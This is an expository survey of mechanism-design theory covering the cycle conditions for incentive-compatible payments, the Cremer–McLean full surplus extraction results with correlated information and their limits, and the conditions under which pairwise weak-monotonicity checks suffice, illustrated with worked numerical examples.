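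The convex function G also explains why the rotation rules fail. If G is smooth, the allocation is its gradient, and the order in which we differentiate G does not matter. With two goods, the effect of the value for good 2 on the amount of good 1 must therefore equal the effect of the value for good 1 on the amount of good 2. Rotating the plane by 60° makes these effects −0.87 and +0.87, so the rule cannot be the gradient of a convex function, although it passes all checks on pairs and triples. Rochet's 1987 paper compares the symmetry conditions to the Slutsky equations, which play the same role in the theory of consumer demand.

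### When others know something about an agent's value

So far each agent's value has depended only on the agent's own type. But an oil company's value for a drilling lease depends on how much oil there is, and its rivals may have surveyed the site too. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) studies auctions in which each bidder has a private *signal* and everyone's signals together determine what the item is worth to each bidder. The paper explains that dominant-strategy incentive compatibility cannot be achieved here, except perhaps in degenerate cases, because a rival's false report can lead an honest bidder to win at a price above the item's true value.

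Suppose bidder 1's signal is 0 or 4, bidder 2's signal is 0 or 10, and the item is worth the sum of the two signals to bidder 1. The rule gives bidder 1 the item after a report of 4 but not after a report of 0. For any fixed report by bidder 2, bidder 1 pays some extra amount when he gets the item. If his signal is 4, he must be willing to pay this amount even when bidder 2's true signal is 0, so it can be at most 4. If his signal is 0, he must be unwilling to pay it even when bidder 2's true signal is 10, so it must be at least 10. No payment can satisfy both conditions.

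*Ex post incentive compatibility* requires only that honesty be best for each agent when the others are honest, whatever their signals turn out to be. If bidder 2 truthfully reports r, any price from r to r + 4 now works. Gui and colleagues remark that their results carry over to this setting with a change of notation. The change is to calculate the type graph's arc lengths, for each list r of the others' reports, as if r were true, and then look for negative cycles as before. Under the dominant-strategy requirement, each arc instead has the smallest length that any true signals of the others could give it. In the example these lengths are 4 and −10, so the cycle has length −6.

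The weaker requirement still rules out some attractive allocation rules. Eden and colleagues describe two bidders, A and B, of whom only A has a signal. When the signal is 0, the item is worth 1 to A and nothing to B. When the signal is 1, it is worth 2 to A and a large amount, say 100, to B. If the item goes to the bidder who values it most, A wins with signal 0 and loses with signal 1. The arc from signal 0 to signal 1 then has length −2 and the return arc has length 1, so the cycle is negative and no payments support the rule. If A wins with signal 0, A must also win with signal 1, which produces a value of 2 instead of 100.

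## Using correlated reports to recover agents' gains, 1985 to the present

Charging an agent an amount that depends only on the other agents' reports does not change the agent's incentives to report truthfully. The expected charge is the same for every type if the others' reports are independent of the agent's type, but it can differ across types if they are correlated. A designer who only has to ensure that no type expects to lose by taking part (interim individual rationality) can use these differences to recover gains that honest agents would otherwise keep.

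The 10-and-4 buyer pays at most 7 as type H and 2 as type L, so H keeps a gain of 3 and L keeps nothing. Suppose a second agent reports "high" with probability 0.6 when the buyer is type H and 0.4 when the buyer is type L. The seller adds a charge a after a high report and b after a low one. To take exactly 3 from H and nothing from L, the charges must satisfy

0.6a + 0.4b = 3 and 0.4a + 0.6b = 0,

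so a = 9 and b = −6.

| Buyer | Payment and utility after "high" | Payment and utility after "low" | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | pays 16, gets −6 | pays 1, gets 9 | 0 |
| L | pays 11, gets −9 | receives 4, gets 6 | 0 |

H pays 5 more than L whatever the second agent reports, so truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy. On average the seller collects 10 from H and 2 from L, which is the full value each type places on its outcome and as much as a seller who knew the buyer's type could collect.

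The correlation can be very weak. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the charges become 76.5 and −73.5. In general, if the probabilities are ½ + δ and ½ − δ, the two charges must differ by 3/(2δ). This difference is finite for every δ above zero but grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

This changes which allocation rules are worth choosing. If type L gets the unit with probability q, the seller can charge L at most 4q, and H, who could claim to be L, keeps 6q. A seller without correlated information therefore has a reason to set q below 1. With the second agent's report, the seller can give the unit to both types at a price of 4 and add a charge of 18 or −12 depending on that report. On average, the added charge takes the remaining 6 from H and nothing from L.

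### When one charge serves every type

Roger Myerson first noticed in 1981 that correlation could let a seller extract the full surplus, according to *Full Surplus Extraction and Consideration Sets* (Pastrian, 2025). *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gave sufficient conditions for full extraction under ex post incentive compatibility, for buyers whose values may depend on one another's characteristics. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) then completely characterised when full extraction is possible, which depends on whether lotteries with the right properties exist.

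For one agent, let π_t(r) be the probability that type t assigns to the list r of the others' reports, and let u(t) be the average gain that type t keeps when honest. A charge z(r) recovers all the gains when

Σᵣ π_t(r) z(r) = u(t) for every type t.

In matrix form this is Πz = u, where the rows of Π are the types' beliefs. Writing each equation as a pair of opposite inequalities puts the system in the form of Farkas' lemma. The two weights on each pair combine into one number y_t of either sign, and the lemma then implies that a solution exists exactly when y·u = 0 for every y with Πᵀy = 0. This condition holds for every pattern of gains u exactly when the only such y is zero. So the designer can recover every pattern of gains exactly when the rows of Π are linearly independent, that is, when Π has full row rank.

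The condition requires at least as many possible lists of the others' reports as the agent has types. When there are that many, almost every belief matrix satisfies it, because a square matrix chosen at random almost never has a determinant of zero.

A more elaborate payment rule does not remove the condition if honesty must be a dominant strategy. Suppose every type gets the unit for certain. An agent who knew the others' reports would choose the report with the lowest payment, so all types must face the same charge for any given reports by the others. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2016), in *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, show that in this case a seller can take all of the agents' gains exactly when the types' values are a linear function of their beliefs.

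### A separate bet for each type

Suppose now that honesty need only be best on average, given the agent's belief about the others and given that they are honest. This is *Bayesian incentive compatibility*. It is weaker than the dominant-strategy requirement, and it lets the designer attach a different charge to each report. Cremer and McLean's construction uses a *side bet* for each type t, meaning a charge z_t(r) that breaks even for type t and costs every other type money:

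π_t·z_t = 0, and π_s·z_t > 0 for every s ≠ t.

Bets can be scaled up, so "more than zero" may be replaced by "at least 1". The system is then π_t·z ≤ 0, −π_t·z ≤ 0, and −π_s·z ≤ −1 for every s ≠ t. Give the first two rows weights α and β and the others weights μ_s. The unknown z cancels when

(α − β) π_t = Σₛ μₛ πₛ,

and the weighted right-hand sides add up to −Σₛ μₛ. An infeasibility certificate therefore exists exactly when this equation holds with some μₛ above zero. The entries of each belief add up to 1, so adding up both sides gives α − β = Σₛ μₛ, which is positive. Dividing by it makes π_t a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. So the bet for type t exists exactly when π_t lies outside the cone that the other beliefs span. For probabilities this is the same as lying outside their convex hull, and the literature calls the condition *convex independence*.

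If every type t has its bet z_t, the designer charges an agent who reports t the average value of t's outcome to type t, plus K times z_t. Type t then breaks even on average. Any other type that reports t loses more on average as K grows, so with finitely many types, a large enough K deters them all. The allocation rule doesn't have to pass the no-negative-cycle test for this argument to work, so the designer can support any allocation rule.

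In the swapped version of the 10-and-4 buyer, L gets the unit for certain and H gets it half the time. H believes the second agent will report high with probability 0.6, and L believes this with probability 0.4. Consider a bet in which the buyer pays 3 after a high report and receives 2 after a low one. It breaks even for L and costs H 1 on average. The seller charges H a flat 5 and charges L 4 plus six times the bet, which is 22 after a high report and −8 after a low one. L then pays 0.4 × 22 − 0.6 × 8 = 4 on average. If H reports L, H pays 0.6 × 22 − 0.4 × 8 = 10 on average for a unit worth 10, so H gains nothing by lying.

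### The gap between the two conditions

The rank condition excludes beliefs that are combinations of the others with weights of any sign, while the cone condition excludes only combinations with non-negative weights. Suppose the others can produce three lists of reports, and an agent has four types with these beliefs:

A = (.4, .4, .2), B = (.4, .2, .4), C = (.2, .4, .4), D = (.2, .2, .6).

Four rows with three entries cannot be linearly independent, and here A + D = B + C = (.6, .6, .8). Any common charge therefore costs A and D together as much as it costs B and C together. If A keeps a gain of 3 and the other types keep nothing, no common charge can take 3 from A and nothing from the others.

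However, the four beliefs are the corners of a parallelogram, so none is a weighted average of the others, and each has its own bet.

| Report | Bet on the three lists | Average cost to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −4, 6, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6, −4, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3, 3, −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The designer adds 3 to the payment for reporting A, three times the bet to the payment for reporting B or C, and one and a half times the bet to the payment for reporting D. On average, type A now pays an extra 3 whatever it reports, and types B, C and D pay nothing extra if they report honestly. But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. An agent who learned that the first list had come up would rather report B, because the designer would then pay the agent 12.

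Albert and colleagues sharpen the conditions for particular values. When every type gets the unit, Bayesian payments can recover the agent's full value if and only if the values fit a concave function of the beliefs. For three types who assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to a high report, values of 4, 7 and 10 allow full recovery under dominant strategies, values of 4, 8 and 10 allow it only under Bayesian payments, and values of 4, 6 and 10 allow it under neither. Albert and colleagues also construct cases with m types in which the best Bayesian mechanism earns (m + 1)/4 times as much revenue as the best dominant-strategy mechanism, or five times as much with 19 types.

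### Undetectable lies

Recovering every gain is more than a designer needs in order to make people honest. Rahman treats the question of honesty alone. Let p(t, r) be the payment when the agent reports t and the others report r, and let ℓ(s, t) be what type t loses on average in outcome value by reporting s. With λ(s, t) as the weight on the constraint that type t does not gain by reporting s, the payments cancel exactly when

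π_t(r) Σₛ λ(s, t) = Σₛ λ(t, s) πₛ(r) for every t and r.

If λ(s, t) is again the number of people of type t who falsely report s, the equation requires more than balance in the type graph. The liars who report t must also be accompanied by the same mixture of reports from the others as the people of type t whom they replace. A designer who sees all the reports then cannot tell the lies from honest reports. Rahman calls such a pattern an undetectable deviation. He uses Farkas' lemma to show that, with finitely many types, payments can support an allocation rule exactly when every undetectable deviation is unprofitable.

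If all types have the same belief, π drops out of the equation and the condition reduces to Rochet's cycle test. Correlation adds equations that the multipliers must satisfy, which shrinks their cone and leaves fewer tests for an allocation rule to pass. Under convex independence, no undetectable deviation exists, so every allocation rule passes.

Rahman also gives an example between these extremes, in which three types assign probabilities 0, ½ and 1 to a high report from the other agent. The middle belief is the average of the other two, so convex independence fails, yet every lie is detectable. If another type claimed to be the first, the other agent's report would sometimes be high, which never happens when the first type reports truthfully. If the first type lied, claims to be the first type would become less frequent, and no other type could replace the missing claims undetected. The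 same argument applies to the third type. The middle type can only lie by claiming to be one of these two, so its lies are detectable too.

Give these beliefs to the types x, y and z of the previous section, whose allocation rule has a negative cycle. The following payments now support it:

| Report | Outcome | Payment after "high" | Payment after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | 4 | 0 |
| y | b | 1 | 1 |
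| z | c | 0 | 4 |

Type x is sure of a low report, so it gets 10 from reporting honestly and 7 from either lie. Type y gets 9 from reporting honestly, 9 from reporting x and 6 from reporting z. Type z gets 10 from reporting honestly, 10 from reporting y and 4 from reporting x. The payments are four times the squared error of a forecast, where reporting x, y or z amounts to forecasting a high report with probability 0, ½ or 1, respectively. Formulas like this, called scoring rules, make an agent's expected payment lowest when its forecast is honest.

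*Elicitability* (2025) explains why Cremer and McLean did not simply use a scoring rule. Taking every gain requires being able to set each type's average payment to any chosen amount, and a scoring rule gives little control over those averages. Suppose type x valued outcome b at 11 instead of 8. The payments above would still keep everyone honest, but a seller could not take the full 10 from each type. If a charge for b costs y 10 on average, its average costs to x and z add up to 20. Since b is worth 11 to each of them, at least one would gain by reporting y.

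Pastrian shows that if agents consider only some of the possible misreports, a type's belief needs to be separated only from the beliefs of types that might imitate it. If x never considers reporting y, the seller can charge 11 for b after a high report and 9 after a low one. Type y then pays 10 on average, and z has no reason to lie because it pays 11 for something worth 11 to it.

### Infinitely many types

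With finitely many types, a single large enough K makes every bet work. With a continuum of types, no such K exists in general, because other types' beliefs can be arbitrarily close to t's. McAfee and Reny's *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (1992) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for leaving agents with arbitrarily small gains. The condition, *probabilistic independence*, is that no type's belief is an average of the types' beliefs, except the trivial average that puts all the weight on that type. In their model, agents first play some game, such as an auction, which leaves type t with a gain u(t). The designer then offers a menu of participation fees that depend on some later event, and each agent picks the fee they expect to be lowest. If the condition holds, a finite menu can leave each type with a gain between zero and ε, for any ε > 0.

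Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, prove this by linear-programming duality. Let the fee meant for type s be u(s) plus a bet z_s, and look for the smallest c such that, for all types s and t,

π_t·z_t ≤ c and u(t) − u(s) − π_t·z_s ≤ c.

The number c measures how far the menu falls short of taking all the agents' gains. The dual problem puts a weight on each constraint, and the weights sum to 1. The bets cancel only if, for each type s that carries weight, π_s is an average of the beliefs of the types t whose constraints against imitating s carry weight. Under probabilistic independence, the only such average puts all its weight on t = s. The right-hand sides u(t) − u(s) are then zero, so the dual value is zero and the infimum of c is at most zero. The proof does not show that any menu attains this infimum, so it establishes that the agents'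 gains can be made smaller than any ε > 0, but not that they can be made zero.

It is sometimes possible to recover nearly all of the agents' gains but not all of them. In Lopomo and colleagues' counterexample, the beliefs trace a curve whose convex hull is shaped like a D with rounded corners, and the beliefs of types 0 and 1 are the two ends of the straight side. Neither belief is an average of others, but the only line that touches the hull at either end runs along the straight side to the other end. A bet that breaks even for type 0 and makes money for nobody therefore breaks even for type 1 as well. If type 1 has the larger gain, it can take type 0's fee and keep the difference, even when the menu is infinite. Tilting the line slightly makes type 1 lose money on the bet but leaves small gains to types near 0. The example contradicts Rahman's earlier argument that infinite menus would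 make full recovery possible in McAfee and Reny's setting.

Honesty alone can also fail with infinitely many types, even if every lie is detectable. In one of Rahman's examples the type t is any number from 0 to 1, and the other agent reports high with probability t. Whoever reports 0 gets a prize, which is worth 1 to every type except type 0, and no other differences in outcome matter. The argument that no payments work has four steps:

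1. Type t must not gain by claiming the prize, so its average payment must be at least 1 less than if it had reported 0.
2. Type 0 never sees a high report and must not gain by reporting t. So after a low report, a report of t cannot be cheaper than a report of 0.
3. The whole reduction must therefore come after a high report, which type t expects with probability only t. After a high report, a report of t must be cheaper than a report of 0 by at least 1/t.
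4. Type 1 always sees a high report and can collect this reduction for certain by reporting t. Its own payment must be at least as low, for every t above 0, and 1/t has no upper limit.

Suitable payments exist for any finite selection of these types. Rahman's general theorem replaces the finite condition with a bound on the ratio between the profit from a lie and the change it causes in the distribution of reports. Here the ratio is unbounded, because types t, 0 and 1 can lie in a way that keeps their total profit well above zero while the change in the distribution goes to zero as t does.

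### Losses, risk and collusion

Full recovery exposes truthful agents to large losses. If no honest agent may lose after any list of reports (ex post IR), type L can pay at most 2 after either a high or a low report. Type H can then claim to be L and keep at least 3 whatever the report, so in this example the correlation is worth nothing to the seller. Limiting losses, rather than ruling them out, has a milder effect. If the buyer can lose at most 9, the seller can still recover the full 3 when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but only about 0.35 when they are 0.51 and 0.49. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, study how a principal should construct the lotteries under such limits. They start from an earlier proposal to reward an agent for one value of the signal and punish all the other values equally. The bet for type D above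 has this form.

If buyers are risk-averse, the seller can still use bets of any size but must compensate buyers for accepting them. The charges of 9 and −6 have a variance of 54 for either type. If a buyer minds each unit of variance as much as a sure loss of 0.1, the seller would have to pay 5.4 in compensation to take a gain of 3. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Jacques Robert with showing that full recovery fails under either limited liability or risk aversion. It adds that full recovery also fails when payments depend on bids alone, as they do in most familiar auctions, because a bid conveys only part of what a bidder knows.

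The bets also give agents a stake in one another's reports. In the 0.6 and 0.4 example, the buyer is better off by 15 when the second agent reports low, and by 150 with 0.51 and 0.49. Unless lying costs the second agent more than that, the two can both gain from a private deal. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, list collusion and competition among sellers among the known reasons why surplus extraction fails.

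### Uncertain beliefs

The seller must also know the agents' beliefs, a much stronger requirement than knowing how likely each type is. If type H actually thinks a high report has probability 0.65, the charges of 9 and −6 cost H 3.75 on average, and H stays out. Albert and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that with even slight uncertainty about beliefs, the best mechanism may do no better than a posted price.

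Lopomo and colleagues assume that the designer knows only a set of possible beliefs for each type and wants payments that work for all of them. For the buyer, let type H's probability of a high report lie anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65 and type L's from 0.35 to 0.45. The seller can add a flat 3 to H's payment, and can add 16.5 to L's after a high report and subtract 13.5 after a low one. Type L then breaks even at 0.45 and gains at lower probabilities. Type H would pay at least 3 extra by claiming to be L, even at 0.55. This works because the two ranges do not touch, and the spread between L's charges has to grow as the ranges get closer. Convex independence for sets generalises this separation. With sets of beliefs, full recovery is neither typical nor exceptional, and when the sets overlap enough, the designer can offer only a single contract, which may be a fixed price.

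### When the seller holds the information

The correlated signal can be something other than another agent's report. In *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025), a seller facing one buyer has a private prediction of the buyer's value. The seller can collect all but an arbitrarily small part of that value if the terms depend on the prediction and the buyer does not see the prediction in advance. Secrecy also matters under ex post IR, which requires that an honest buyer never lose. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) recalls a theorem of Fu, Liaw, Lu and Tang (2018) that, under this constraint, a seller's revenue from a private signal can be arbitrarily many times the revenue from a public one.

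Keeping the signal secret is difficult if people deal with the same mechanism repeatedly. Doval and Smolin (2025), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, consider a buyer who values a good at ½ or 1 and a seller who knows whether demand is low or high, each with probability ½. The buyer's value is 1 with probability ⅓ when demand is low and ⅔ when it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high. A buyer with value ½ expects to pay ½, and a buyer with value 1 expects to pay 1, so the seller captures all of the buyer's gains. But the first purchase reveals the state of demand, and the buyer then returns only if the good is free. Doval and Smolin require that agents remain willing to participate and report truthfully given what repeated use of the mechanism reveals. Under this requirement, when agents' values do not depend on the hidden state, the designer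 can do no better than disclose it, and correlation no longer allows full recovery of the agents' gains.

Bidders can lose their gains even when their information is independent. *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (2026) studies a seller who designs the signals from which bidders learn about their own values. The signals must be independent across bidders. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, can still have an equilibrium that gives the seller the full surplus. That equilibrium is fragile because some bidders are indifferent between several bids, but a slightly different design has a strict equilibrium that gives the seller nearly all of it. The seller does this by controlling what bidders know, whereas bidders in Cremer and McLean's auctions know their own values from the start.

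### How typical is the condition?

With a fixed finite number of types and enough lists of reports, convex independence holds for almost all beliefs, which seems to imply that private information is almost never worth anything. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this conclusion depends on how "almost all" is defined. Full recovery requires beliefs to determine preferences. If two types have the same belief but value the unit at 10 and 8, every charge costs them the same on average, so when both get the unit, the type that values it at 10 keeps at least 2.

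A model with a fixed list of types, each with its own belief, almost by construction has no pair of types with the same belief and different values. But the family of these models is not convex. Someone unsure which of two models is right can use a mixture of them, which contains the types of both. If one of the two models has such a pair, so does every mixture that gives that model positive weight. Full recovery is therefore impossible in almost all models of a convex family that includes at least one model with such a pair.

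The replies, which Lopomo and colleagues survey, concern the meaning of "almost all". Heifetz and Neeman use a measure-theoretic notion, which compares the sizes of sets much as length does. Paulo Barelli (2009) and Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong (2011) use a topological notion, by which a set is large if it contains models arbitrarily close to every model and sufficiently small changes to a model in the set do not lead out of it. The overlap of countably many such sets is also large. A set can be large in the topological sense but small in the measure-theoretic sense. On a line, for example, a collection of open intervals can come arbitrarily close to every point and still have a tiny total length. Models in which beliefs determine preferences are typical in the topological sense. In 2013 Chen and Xiong extended the result to full recovery by showing that a mechanism that takes all but ε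 under one model also does so under all sufficiently similar models.

Both notions determine only whether suitable bets exist, not how large they must be. A buyer with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 satisfies the condition, as does one with 0.6 and 0.4, but the first must accept a bet with ten times the spread.

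## When pairwise checks are enough, 2003 onwards

Rochet's theorem requires checking every cycle of types, which is laborious by hand and gives little sense of what a rule must look like. Archer and Kleinberg (2008), in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, knew of only one mechanism designed by working directly with the cycle inequalities. The pairwise condition, weak monotonicity, is easier to interpret. If changing the type from s to t changes the outcome from α to β, then type t's monetary value for β minus its value for α must be at least as large as the same difference for type s.

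A single pair of types can be enough to reject a rule. In the supplement to *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (2006), Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues consider a rule that gives two agents one object each and maximizes the smaller of their values for the objects they receive. Agent 2 values objects a and b at 1 and 2. If agent 1 values them at 4 and 10, the rule gives agent 1 object a. If agent 1 values them at 0.5 and 2, it gives agent 1 object b. These two types of agent 1 get a total value of 4 + 2 = 6 from their assigned objects but would get 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 if they swapped, so no payments make the rule truthful.

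Passing every pairwise check is enough for some sets of possible types but not for others, as the types x, y and z showed.

### Types on a line

Suppose the type is a number, the agent's value for one unit of a good, and type t gets the unit with probability f(t). The arc from s to t then has length t(f(t) − f(s)). Take a type m between s and t. The direct arc exceeds the route through m by

ℓ(s, t) − ℓ(s, m) − ℓ(m, t) = (t − m)(f(m) − f(s)).

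If f never decreases, the two factors cannot have opposite signs, whether s is below or above t. So an arc that skips types is at least as long as the chain of arcs through those types.

Now take any cycle and replace each arc with the chain through all the cycle's types that lie between its ends. This does not increase the total length. The new route moves only between neighbouring types and returns to its start, so it crosses each gap upwards as often as downwards. It therefore splits into two-type cycles between neighbours, each of length (t − s)(f(t) − f(s)), which is not negative when f never decreases. If f does decrease somewhere, the two types concerned form a negative cycle. Payments therefore exist exactly when f never decreases, which Roger Myerson proved for single-object auctions in 1981.

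For example, suppose the 10-and-4 buyer has a third possible type M, who values the unit at 7 and gets it with probability ¾. Without M, type H must pay between 2 and 5 more than type L. The chains through M narrow this range to 2.75–4.25.

The argument doesn't need values that are proportional to the type. In general, the direct arc exceeds the route through m by what the change from f(s) to f(m) is worth to t, minus what it is worth to m. This difference is never negative if outcomes have an order, higher types get higher outcomes, and higher types gain more from any move up the order. Economists call the last property single crossing. Numbering the types is not enough, since x, y and z could be numbered 1, 2 and 3. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to insurance customers, each described by a single number. An outcome there is a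 function that specifies how much of each possible loss the customer bears. If these functions satisfy an ordering condition called submodularity, every cycle passes.

### A graph on outcomes

When types are lists of values, they usually have no order to build chains from. Gui and colleagues instead hold the others' reports fixed and group types by the outcome they receive. Two types with the same outcome must pay the same amount, because otherwise the one who pays more would copy the other's report. A truthful payment rule therefore sets one price for each outcome.

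Let R(α) be the set of types that get outcome α. The *outcome graph* has a node for each outcome and an arc from α to β of length

ℓ(α, β) = inf {v(β, t) − v(α, t) : t in R(β)},

the smallest margin by which any type that gets β prefers it to α. Prices keep everyone honest exactly when the price of β exceeds the price of α by at most ℓ(α, β), for every pair of outcomes. As in the type graph, such prices exist exactly when there is no negative cycle. With finitely many outcomes the graph is finite, even if there are infinitely many types. Weak monotonicity means that ℓ(α, β) + ℓ(β, α) is never negative.

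Suppose now that the value of each outcome is a linear function of the type. The types t that satisfy

v(β, t) − v(α, t) ≤ ℓ(α, β) for every other outcome β

form a polyhedron Q(α), a region with flat sides. If all pairwise checks pass, every type that gets α lies in Q(α), so the polyhedra together cover the whole type set. Any type strictly inside Q(α) must get α.

### A type with no outcome

Gui and colleagues first consider unrestricted preferences, where a type lists a real value for each of finitely many outcomes and every such list is a possible type. Let x(α) be the value that type x assigns to outcome α. Suppose every pair of outcomes passes the pairwise check but the cycle α₁ → α₂ → … → αᵣ → α₁ has negative length. They derive a contradiction in four steps.

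1. For each outcome on the cycle, take the inequality of its polyhedron that concerns the next outcome, and reverse it with a small margin ε > 0. This gives x(αⱼ₊₁) − x(αⱼ) ≥ ℓ(αⱼ, αⱼ₊₁) + ε.
2. For each outcome α off the cycle, choose some outcome β on it and reverse the corresponding inequality in the same way. The system now contains one reversed inequality for each outcome.
3. Apply Farkas' lemma to this system. Lower bounds on differences contradict one another only if they add up to a positive number around some cycle. The chosen arcs contain only the original cycle, whose length is negative and stays negative if ε is small enough. So some list x satisfies all the reversed inequalities.
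4. This x violates an inequality of every polyhedron, so it lies in none of them, and the rule assigns it no outcome. But x is a possible type, and the rule assigns an outcome to every type.

In the x, y, z example, the arcs from a to b, from b to c and from c to a each have length −1. With ε = 1, the reversed inequalities are x(b) ≥ x(a), x(c) ≥ x(b) and x(a) ≥ x(c), so a solution must value all three outcomes equally. The average of the three types is a solution because it values every outcome at 29/3.

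If the designer adds this average type to the rule, a pairwise check fails whichever outcome the type gets. If the average type gets a, the check against type y fails, because y gets b, which it values at 10, but values a at 11. The average type is indifferent between the outcomes, so the check reduces to 10 ≥ 11, which is false. The check against z fails in the same way if the average type gets b, and the check against x fails if it gets c. Pairwise checks on x, y and z alone don't detect the problem because the type set doesn't include the average type.

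If type x values outcome a at 14, the rule becomes feasible. The average type then values a at 11 and the other two outcomes at 29/3, and the rule can assign it c without failing any pairwise check.

### Values between 0 and 1

The argument works only if x is a possible type. If every value must lie between 0 and 1, the reversed inequalities may have solutions only outside that range. For instance, if ℓ(α, β) = 1, the reversed inequality requires x(β) to exceed x(α) by more than 1. Gui and colleagues therefore cap each right-hand side at 1.

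The cap causes trouble only for a *tight pair*, with ℓ(α, β) = 1 and ℓ(β, α) = −1. In a tight pair, every type that gets β values β at 1 and α at 0, yet some types with values arbitrarily close to these get α. The proof first covers rules with no tight pairs. It starts with a negative cycle that has as few outcomes as possible. Every stretch of this cycle is shorter than 1, because otherwise the direct arc, which is never longer than 1, could replace the stretch and leave a smaller negative cycle. It is therefore possible to choose values between 0 and 1 for the outcomes on the cycle. The proof then raises these values together until the largest equals 1 and gives every outcome off the cycle a value of 0. The result is again a possible type with no outcome.

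If a counterexample has a tight pair containing outcome α, we can merge outcomes by giving α to every type that got α or one of its tight partners. The new rule has fewer outcomes, but it still passes all pairwise checks and has a negative cycle. A counterexample with the fewest outcomes therefore has no tight pair, and by the previous argument no such counterexample exists.

### Convex type sets

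Two groups proved pairwise theorems for particular kinds of auction in 2003: Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen, and Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan. They then wrote *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (2006) together. In 2005 Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved the most general result of this kind, which holds for any convex type set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. All the theorems in the table assume finitely many outcomes and a deterministic rule, which never uses a lottery.

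| Theorem | Types for which pairwise checks are sufficient |
|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues, unrestricted preferences | All lists of values for the outcomes, where the values may be any real numbers, any non-negative numbers, or any numbers from 0 to 1 |
| Gui and colleagues, bundles of goods | The same three ranges, with one value for each bundle; also when a larger bundle is never worth less than a smaller one inside it |
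| Gui and colleagues, identical units | Values from 0 to 1 for each successive unit, never rising from one unit to the next |
| Bikhchandani and colleagues, rich domains | All lists of non-negative values that respect a fixed ranking of the outcomes, which may be complete, partial or empty |
| Bikhchandani and colleagues, bounded domains | Outcomes in a complete ranking, with the lowest worth zero to everyone. Each step up the ranking adds between 0 and a fixed cap. The steps are either independent or, as fractions of their caps, never rise |
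| Saks and Yu | Any convex set of lists of values |

In their supplementary material, Ashlagi and colleagues give a short proof of Saks and Yu's theorem by cutting the type set into pieces. A negative cycle would involve finitely many types, so it is enough to consider all weighted averages of those types. For each outcome α, let D(α) be the set of types that prefer α to every other outcome β by at least ℓ(β, α). Every type that gets α is in D(α).

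Suppose some type lies in all these regions. Its value for α minus its value for β is at least ℓ(β, α), and the reverse difference is at least ℓ(α, β). The two differences sum to zero, and by weak monotonicity the two lengths sum to at least zero, so each difference equals the corresponding length. Every arc length is therefore a difference between two of this type's values, and these differences sum to zero around any cycle.

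If the regions have no type in common, choose a smallest group of them with no common type. A hyperplane separates one of these regions from the intersection of the others. On one side of the hyperplane, one outcome no longer occurs, and on the other, a smaller group of regions has no common type. Repeating this finitely many times divides the types into pieces on which payments exist.

The last step joins neighbouring pieces by making honest agents' utilities agree where the pieces meet. Weak monotonicity ensures that the slope of this utility never falls along any straight line from one piece to the other, so no type on one side gains by reporting a type on the other. The line stays inside the type set because the set is convex.

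Later work relaxes the assumption that an outcome's value is linear in the type. *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments* assumes a convex type set, finitely many outcomes and values that vary continuously with the type. Payments then exist exactly when they exist for the types on every straight line through the set. Checking pairs on each line is not enough, because with non-linear values the types on a line can have a negative cycle even if every pair passes the check. *Convex Choice* (2024) shows that pairwise checks are enough if, for any two outcomes and any difference in price, the types that strictly prefer one to the other form a convex set.

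A convex type set also removes slack from the prices. If a buyer can value a unit only at 4 or 10, and gets it only at 10, the price can be anything from 4 to 10. If any value from 0 to 10 is possible and the unit goes to buyers with values of 6 or more, the arcs of the outcome graph have lengths 6 and −6, and the price must be 6. Cuff, Hong and colleagues (2012) prove a general version. Suppose the value of each outcome ranges independently over an interval, and a mild regularity condition holds. Then if no cycle between two outcomes has negative length, every cycle has length zero.

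Edelman and Weymark, in *The Structure of Dominant Strategy Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, show that, with finitely many outcomes, any rule that payments support on a type set, even one with gaps, extends to all lists of values. The extension keeps the price of each outcome and gives each new type the outcome it likes best at those prices. Together with Saks and Yu's theorem, this implies that payments exist on any type set exactly when the designer can extend the rule to all weighted averages of the types without failing a pairwise check. The x, y, z rule cannot be extended this way to the average type.

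### Type sets with gaps

A connected type set does not make weak monotonicity sufficient. Suppose the type set consists of the three sides of the triangle with corners x, y and z. The outcome changes from a to b five-sixths of the way from x to y, from b to c five-sixths of the way from y to z, and from c to a five-sixths of the way from z to x. Every pairwise check still passes, but the negative cycle remains. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a similar example.

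Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, show that when rules may use lotteries, the type set must be nearly convex for pairwise checks to be enough. They consider rules that use finitely many lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, where a lottery's probabilities may add up to less than 1. If the closure of the type set (the set plus its boundary points) is convex, pairwise checks suffice for every such rule. If the closure is not convex and the set has at least two dimensions, some such rule passes every pairwise check but no payments make it truthful.

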